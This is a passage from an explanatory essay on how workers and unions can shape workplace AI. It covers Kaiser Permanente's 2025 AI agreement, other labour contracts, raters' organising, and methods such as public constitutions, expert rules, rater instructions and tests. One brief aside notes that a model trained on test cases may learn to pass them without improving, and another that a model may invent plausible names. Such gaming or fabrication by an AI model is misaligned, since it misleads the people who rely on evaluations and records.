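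Kraft and Bansler expected the approach to be even less useful in the United States. Only about 15% of American workers belonged to unions, and employers could use words such as "participation" and "empowerment" for programmes they controlled. Even so, one of the most detailed recent agreements on AI comes from an American employer.

### Kaiser Permanente: a right to be heard

Kaiser Permanente, which sells health insurance and provides care, has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. The two have had a formal partnership since 1997, with joint teams and training programmes.

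Between May and August 2025, a group of 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times, for two or three days each time, to work out an agreement on AI. The group heard from doctors, researchers and a teachers' union. MIT Sloan's researchers observed more than 150 hours of these talks, but not management's private meetings. They were not complete outsiders, because one of them, Thomas Kochan, had earlier advised both sides on how to involve workers in AI decisions, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the researchers' report.

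The time and expert help resemble those of a Scandinavian investigation group, but this was a joint group with management. The union side also met privately but did not investigate Kaiser's systems on its own.

Union members and managers disagreed most about when workers should become involved. Union members wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a tool. They described cases in which Kaiser had asked for their views only after the key decisions, or had asked and then ignored the answers. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for a rollout. They cited confidential negotiations with suppliers, the technical knowledge needed to choose a product, and the many parts of Kaiser that buy technology separately. One manager also feared that a promise to involve workers from "inception" would lead to many formal complaints, because nobody could say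 exactly when an idea began.

The union side also asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use, but management repeatedly said this might not be feasible. When union members proposed joining existing technology committees, management objected that those committees dealt with confidential, financial and technical matters.

The result, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), has two main parts. A national task force of five union and five management members discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions. It may hear about planned rollouts and possible purchases, bring in experts, identify training needs and make recommendations. It can also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. The task force reviews a project in a single region only if its members agree to do so.

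The second part uses Kaiser's unit-based teams, of which there are more than 3,500. In each team, frontline workers, managers and often doctors from one department discuss how to improve their work. The teams are to receive training in innovation and can propose uses for AI. Kaiser is to improve the database that tracks their projects, so that teams can see what others have tried. The subgroup never decided which body would pass the best ideas to the task force.

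Neither body can block a tool. If Kaiser planned to introduce automatic handover notes in every region, the task force could recommend that the notes name a person responsible for each open task, but Kaiser could decline. If one region bought the tool on its own, the nurses there might have to rely on their unit-based teams and on local negotiations over its effects, which the agreement leaves in place.

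On the four kinds of influence, the agreement therefore gives workers the following:

- **Purchase:** union members may discuss possible purchases, but have no vote on them and no guaranteed list of what Kaiser already owns.
- **Deployment:** they can recommend changes, help to solve problems during a rollout and bargain locally over its effects.
- **Monitoring:** Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", about new AI that will monitor productivity or performance. The union can pursue a dispute about this only under its local contract.
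- **Behaviour of the model:** teams can suggest what a tool should do, but the agreement gives them no right to test or change the underlying model.

The agreement also calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Managers had argued that the law already required licensed clinicians to make their own decisions. Union members wanted similar protection for the judgment of unlicensed staff, and the final text refers to "professional practice" partly to include these staff. The agreement does not specify who decides when intervention is appropriate.

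The Alliance of Health Care Unions claimed in its summary for members, *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026), to have won "guardrails" against bias, misuse and unaccountable monitoring. MIT Sloan's researchers concluded that the agreement sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. The wording supports their conclusion, because it commits both sides to avoiding bias but provides no test for bias and no penalty.

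The workers' firmest protection is the job and income security that the unions negotiated early in the partnership, before the AI agreement, for workers affected by restructuring or new technology. Those terms remain in force, so a nurse may have a stronger claim to another job if AI replaces her than to a change in the AI tool she has to use.

### Where the promise sits

Kaiser and the Alliance unions had already settled the AI text, but they nearly lost the agreement in a wider dispute over pay and other economic terms. The dispute led to a five-day strike by Alliance unions in October 2025 and a four-week strike by one of them early in 2026. Kaiser then ended national negotiations and dealt with the unions locally.

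Sources disagree about which document contains the AI commitments. MIT Sloan's report describes them as an addendum to each local contract. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance member that represents nurses and other health workers in Oregon, told its members that they would go into a separate Partnership Addendum.

US labour law requires employers to negotiate over mandatory subjects, such as pay and working conditions, but lets them refuse to negotiate over permissive ones. OFNHP explained that mandatory subjects would move to local contracts, where a union can file a grievance (a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract). The Partnership Addendum would contain the permissive subjects. If the AI text is in the Addendum, the union may find it harder to enforce and renegotiate.

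OFNHP's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and OFNHP states that all Alliance unions have the same structure. It also fits Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a proposed memorandum that attaches the Addendum to the 2018 partnership agreement. "Addendum to each local agreement" may be a loose description of the same document.

Under that proposal, the Addendum would initially run until 31 December 2026, while the two sides discuss how to rebuild their partnership. If they cannot agree on a new period, the Addendum and its AI promises would last as long as the partnership agreement.

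The task force was due within 120 days of ratification. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced on 16 April that workers had ratified 52 agreements, so the deadline was mid-August at the latest. A search found no public report that the task force had started work. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in late September, reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. It is too early to know whether the agreement has changed any tool.

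### Strikes, bans and enforceable clauses

Other Kaiser employees have opposed its use of AI more openly. In March 2026, up to 2,400 psychologists, social workers and other therapists in California held a one-day strike over AI, according to Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* (2026). They warned of risks to patients and to their own jobs. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, is not part of the Alliance.

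KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* describes how the therapists later took their case to city officials, arguing that Kaiser's proposed contract terms would undermine care. Kaiser answered that it remained focused on timely, high-quality services. The city has some leverage because Kaiser is the largest health insurer for city employees. The therapists were mainly trying to influence deployment. A strike or public hearing can put pressure on Kaiser over an unpopular tool, but does not by itself give therapists a role in buying, monitoring or changing it.

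In 2023, the Writers Guild of America won limits on how Hollywood studios could use AI. The studios had first rejected its proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology, and the writers went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract, which ran until May 2026, barred studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated.

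Like Kaiser's task force, the studios' first offer promised discussion without a right to refuse. The final contract gave writers much firmer control over deployment, but it did not let them choose the studios' AI products or decide how developers trained them. The guild only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful or broke the contract.

Bans like these suit a job with a clear product, such as a script. They would be harder to write for a handover note, since nurses may want a tool that drafts the note but object to how it treats a missing test result. Their agreement would need to cover how the tool performs as well as whether it is used.

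The journalists' contract at Politico, an American news company, comes closer. It requires 60 days' notice of new technology that would substantially affect their work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. The union complained about AI-written summaries of live political events and a tool that produced reports for subscribers. In November 2025 an arbitrator, an outsider who settles disputes under a contract, found that Politico had broken the agreement. The journalists had no part in choosing the tools, but they could challenge how Politico used them because the contract set conditions that an arbitrator could check. Kaiser's promise to uphold "transparency and accountability" would be much harder for an arbitrator to test.

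Some European workers have legal rights that go further than most Scandinavian data agreements did. German employees can elect a works council, which represents the staff of a workplace and is separate from the union. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the council can delay a purchase until the two sides agree on conditions.

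But that right applies only when a system lets the employer monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT at work. The employees used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer could not see their activity. The works council therefore could not block ChatGPT under the monitoring rule, regardless of the quality of its answers.

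These rights give unions little influence over the model itself, because the employer who signs the contract has usually bought the AI from another company. The American Federation of Teachers has instead worked directly with several AI companies. One of its staff told the Kaiser group that this brings teachers' concerns into the design of new tools, and described developers as "hungry" for such contact. But a developer that does not employ the teachers has no duty to bargain with them, so the arrangement lasts only while both sides find it useful.

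### Have raters organised?

Raters are workers too, and their choices affect a model more directly than any of these contracts do. Some have organised, mostly over pay, job security and working conditions.

In 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They had worked for contractors that served Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. Some had read or watched disturbing material so that companies could remove it or train software to recognise it. They wanted better pay and mental health care. Kenyan data workers have also formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns on similar issues.

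In the United States, people who rated Google's search results for a contractor campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union and, early in 2023, won a raise to roughly $14 an hour. That May, one of them, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to members of Congress that raters had too little time to check answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and that this could make the chatbot dangerous. His complaint concerned both working conditions and the quality of the training data, because a rater with only a few minutes to judge a long medical answer may have to reward it just for sounding right.

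Raters at another Google contractor, GlobalLogic, also tried to organise. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers believed the company was punishing them for speaking up.

Freelance workers have come closer to influencing the tasks themselves. In 2014, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, wrote guidelines for academics who hire them. The guidelines covered topics such as fair pay, realistic time estimates and the rejection of finished work. Academics could promise to follow the guidelines, but nobody could force them to.

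In Germany, several crowdwork platforms have signed a code of conduct that commits them to clear task descriptions and reasonable deadlines. Since 2017, workers have been able to take disputes to an ombuds office supported by the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Under such a code, a rater could object that an instruction was too vague to follow, but would have no right to object that a clear instruction was wrong.

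None of these efforts gave raters a right to negotiate the rating instructions. This may be partly because a contractor often employs the raters while the AI company writes the instructions. Raters who win recognition from the contractor can bargain over pay, but the contractor may have no authority to change the instructions. To negotiate those, raters would also need to bargain with the AI company.

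Workers who fear losing their jobs also have good reason to ask for security before they ask for a say over the systems. The Örebro repair workers began to question their planning system after winning fixed wages, and they had the support of a national union. A rater on a temporary contract who questions the instructions may receive no more tasks.

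## How could a group's conclusions enter a model's training?

The nurses' investigation group wants every open task in a handover note to name the person responsible for it. Even if the hospital agrees, it can't change the model, which belongs to another company. Someone has to turn the demand into a form the developer can use, and there are five main routes. The developer can add a principle to the model's constitution, change the instructions for its raters, train the model on notes that nurses have written or corrected, or turn the nurses' failure cases into tests. The union can also negotiate conditions on the model's use without changing the model itself.

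The demand might read like this in three of these forms:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | Choose the note that names the person responsible for each open task. |
| Rater instruction | List the open tasks in the patient's record. Mark the note down for each task without a name, and for each name that the record does not support. |
| Test case | A blood test is due at 22:00, and the record shows that Dr Lund will act on the result. The note passes if it lists the test as open and names Dr Lund. |

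A model could satisfy the principle by inventing a name, or by naming the nurse who has just gone home. The rater instruction rules this out, but only if raters can see the patient's record and recognise an open task. Someone who has never worked on a ward may not realise that an unanswered call to the pharmacy is an open task. The test case is the most precise, but a model could pass it and still omit who is responsible for a wound dressing. It also needs a companion case in which nobody has taken the task and the correct note records that, so that the model isn't rewarded for guessing.

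### A constitution from the public

Principles enter training through Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. The model first criticises and revises its own answers to fit the principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. An AI model then chooses which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters in training the reward model. A principle preserves the group's aim in words that anyone can read and dispute, but it leaves out the cases that led the group to adopt it.

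*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether members of the public could supply the principles. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

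Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers provided 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed demands that a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They would have removed a nurse's proposal that the tool phone the doctor about an urgent result, because it concerns the product around the model.

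To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement, multiplied the two shares, and kept statements that scored above a threshold of about 0.72. A statement with 90% support in both groups scored 0.81 and was included, while one with 98% in the first group and 60% in the second scored 0.59 and was left out. This method stops a majority from imposing a principle on a large minority, but it also drops anything that only the minority wants. If agency nurses formed one of the groups, they could block a rule favouring short notes but could not get one favouring full notes adopted.

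The researchers accepted statements in order of score until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles.

### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept the rest of the training identical. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended more than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

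The two models had almost the same abilities:

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a rating system from chess. A gap of 22 points means people would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness, although they describe this gap as only just statistically significant. Their text treats the higher score as better, but their table's heading is "harmfulness", so it's unclear which model did better.

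The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers tested whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer it. The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The models also responded differently to controversial questions. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model declined more often when asked for political opinions, which made its answers two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, even though Americans had written its principles.

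The experiment shows that principles from outside a company can change a model's behaviour without greatly reducing its abilities. It does not show that a public process was necessary, because Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by adding their own principles on accessibility. Participants voted on statements without discussing them, so the experiment tested public input rather than organised deliberation. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views. Participants also did not decide how to resolve conflicts between principles. If one principle favours short notes and another favours a name for every task, the model has to resolve the conflict itself.

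A group that gets its principle into a constitution also can't assume that the model will follow it. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", with negative ones, such as "least unreliable". When an AI model used the principles to choose between answers, its choices were closer to people's with the positive ones. But models trained on a constitution did well on negative principles and struggled with positive ones. The nurses might therefore want the developer to try both "names a person for each task" and "leaves no task without a name".

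Kyrychenko and colleagues also reduced a constitution from 58 principles to 15 while keeping strong results on tests of safety and reasoning. Those tests would not show whether a principle about handover notes had been lost, so the nurses would need their own test.

### Aims from the public, rules from experts

People who vote on a model's behaviour express both what they want and what they think will achieve it. A patient may want the safest handover but be wrong about which format is safest. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, tried to separate the two by asking the public for aims and experts for rules. They did this for three kinds of mental health request to a chatbot, from general questions to high-risk situations.

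About 300 Americans took part in an online discussion, and GPT-4 drafted aims from statements that had support across different parts of the population. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in two hours of workshops. About 300 other members of the public then voted on the revised drafts. The final sets of aims had 96% to 98% support overall, and at least 92% in every group the researchers checked, including groups defined by religion and political party.

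With help from GPT-4, the experts then developed 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request. They judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim. A rule's weight is the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the aims. An AI model scores how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and the answer's overall score is the weighted average of these scores.

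Suppose a rule that handover notes name a person for each task has a weight of 0.6, and a rule that they fit on one page has a weight of 0.2. A two-page note with all the names scores 1 on the first rule and −1 on the second, so its overall score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. The weights settle the conflict between brevity and names, whereas Collective Constitutional AI left such conflicts to the model.

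To check the method, experts rated 65 chatbot answers against the aims. Their ratings correlated at 0.841 with the automatic scores. This suggests that a developer could use the scores to train a model or test it before release, although the researchers did not train one. The check compares the scores with expert opinion, so it doesn't show whether people in distress would be better off.

People agree more easily on aims than on how to achieve them, which also makes the near-unanimous support less impressive than it looks. Konya and colleagues note that support was 76% in an earlier process, in which the public approved a full policy on mental health answers. Disagreements can return when experts write the rules, and the public has no vote at that stage. Patients and nurses would probably agree that no task should go undone, but they could disagree about a record of waiting times.

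The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal. Nurses know how tasks get lost between shifts, so the investigation group could write the rules itself. If the hospital or the developer appoints the experts, they may adopt the union's aim but write rules that require very little of either company.

### Instructions for raters

Instructions can preserve more of a group's discussion than a principle can, because they can include examples and reasons as well as a general rule. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* gives some evidence on how to write them. Two experts had met weekly for six months to improve their instructions for labelling remarks in tutoring sessions. The researchers went back to the first draft and had six AI models apply it to 6,595 remarks. Experts then labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed, and an AI model used the experts' explanations of their labels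 to rewrite the draft.

AI models that followed the rewritten instructions matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the instructions that had taken six months. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules without seeing the remarks, the best result was 60.5%. So the nurses may help a developer more by judging difficult notes and giving reasons than by refining a general rule. The six months of meetings were still useful because they also produced the agreed labels that the researchers used as the right answers. Human raters might respond to the instructions differently.

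Even with good instructions, the group loses control once raters start work. A rater may decide, for example, that "night team" counts as a name. The developer then combines the ratings, and averaging them can make a majority's favourite come second.

### Corrected notes

Nurses can also write good notes or correct the tool's drafts, and the developer can train the model to produce similar notes. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT in the same way. This method suits tacit knowledge, and it lets nurses write kinds of notes that the tool has never offered.

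The developer still has to guess what the corrections have in common. If the nurses' notes happen to be long, the model may learn to write long notes. Nurses may also use knowledge that the tool doesn't have. Suppose a nurse adds "Dr Lund will check the result" because she has just spoken to him, but the record doesn't mention the conversation. If the developer trains on many such corrections, the model may learn to supply plausible names without evidence. The nurses would need to mark facts that came from outside the record, and remove patients' details before sharing anything.

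### Tests and contracts

A test records the failure itself in a form that others can check and repeat on every new version of the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes tests of this kind for the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. They could easily miss a failure that matters only on hospital wards, so the union may have to maintain its own tests.

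A test doesn't change a model unless someone acts on the result. If a developer trains on the test cases, the model may learn to pass them without handling similar cases any better. The nurses could give the developer half of their cases and keep the rest to test the trained model.

A contract can require the hospital to act. The Kaiser agreement gives workers a right to be heard but includes no such requirement. A stronger clause might require the hospital to run the nurses' tests before every update, and to stop using automatic notes if more than 2% leave out a responsible person. An arbitrator could check whether the hospital had complied. The clause would still apply if the hospital changed supplier, whereas changes to one company's model might not carry over to another's.

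This route keeps the union's bargaining power but applies to a single employer, which may only be able to switch the tool off or press the supplier for a better version. A contract also fixes the group's conclusions until the next negotiation, so the nurses would need the right to add test cases as they discover new failures.

### Who decides at the developers?

A union that wants to change the model itself has to persuade the developer. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final text. Outsiders can contribute through feedback forms, public criticism and the company's consultations.

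OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such consultation, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants worked alone, ranking four answers to each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected. They also explained their choices and could write their own criteria for a good answer. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

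OpenAI's researchers used an AI model to find patterns in the disagreements and draft changes. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the AI had missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

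The latest revision, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, appeared in October 2026 and reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

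Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company says that it uses the new version in training and that the content directly shapes the model's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and credits contributors "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models.

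Anthropic also collects users' views. Nearly 81,000 people took part in a study, published in March 2026, about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses its research on people's experiences to change Claude's behaviour and design new tests.

In these consultations, the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A nurses' union could send its findings to either company, but it would be one voice among many, with no right to a reply. It may have more influence over the firm that sells the handover tool, because that firm needs hospitals as customers and can change the tool without changing the underlying model.

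### Change the model or the local instructions?

The seller can often meet the nurses' demand with local instructions, text that it adds to every request before the model writes a note. These are usually a better place than training for a rule from one ward. Another hospital may assign open tasks to a role, such as "doctor on call", because the person changes at midnight. Someone who asks a general chatbot to summarise a family argument probably doesn't want a responsible person named beside each unresolved point.

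OpenAI's rules allow for such differences. Users and companies that build on its models can change defaults such as tone and format, but they can't override the hard rules, which mainly concern serious harm. OpenAI also warned in its 2025 consultation that the more authority a rule had, the less likely the company was to accept public proposals about it. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

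Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, give an example of priorities that depend on place and use. They asked a group of MIT students and a group of professionals from India what mattered in an AI history tutor. Participants talked with the tutor, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then met to agree on the most relevant ones. Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian group was mainly concerned with religious and colonial bias and the MIT group with race and cultural framing, a difference that a general rule against bias would have hidden.

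One participant also raised the question of scope. If an American student asks about the first president, the tutor should just name George Washington, but if the student asks who invented printing, it should mention earlier work in Korea and China as well as Gutenberg. Soni and colleagues suggest using such discussions to write rater guidelines, tests and local instructions. Their study was a pilot with unrepresentative groups, and they did not train a model on the results.

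The nurses could divide their demand in the same way. The local instructions could include "Name the person responsible for each open task", while "Never invent a name" could apply to the general model, because false names would be harmful in almost any document.

Local instructions are also quicker to change and easier to reverse, and the union can read them and bargain over their wording. But the model may not follow them reliably, especially in a long record with many tasks, and an update to the model can change how it interprets them. Nor can instructions supply a name that nobody entered in the record. If tests show that the model keeps missing open tasks despite clear instructions, the problem is its ability, and the union has good reason to ask for a change in training. The seller could then train a separate version on corrected notes, leaving the general model unchanged.

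### Could simulated nurses replace real ones?

All five routes depend on conclusions that took eight nurses months to reach. A developer might hope to get the same conclusions in an afternoon by having eight AI agents play nurses and discuss the tool.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared simulated groups with 100 real ones that had worked on a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one AI agent for each participant and gave it that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents then discussed the puzzle, using either the chat or the reasoning setting of the same DeepSeek model.

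About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always took part. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of these groups, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in the chat setting and 95.6% in the reasoning setting.

The agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the groups in the reasoning setting agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, 91.0% of groups in the reasoning setting reached identical answers even though agents could not see one another's messages, so most of their agreement did not come from discussion.

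The puzzle has a correct answer, and Shao tested only two families of models, so the error could be larger or smaller for handover notes. It could also go in the other direction, since Shao mentions a subjective task on which the agents agreed too little. A developer therefore couldn't correct a simulation just by subtracting some of the agreement. If all eight simulated nurses chose the short note, three real ones might still object. The simulation would also leave out the paper list in a nurse's pocket unless someone had already told the developer about it.

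Simulations could still help a real group prepare. Several AI models could apply the nurses' draft rule to a few hundred invented patient records, and the nurses could then spend their meeting on the records where the models disagreed about who was responsible.
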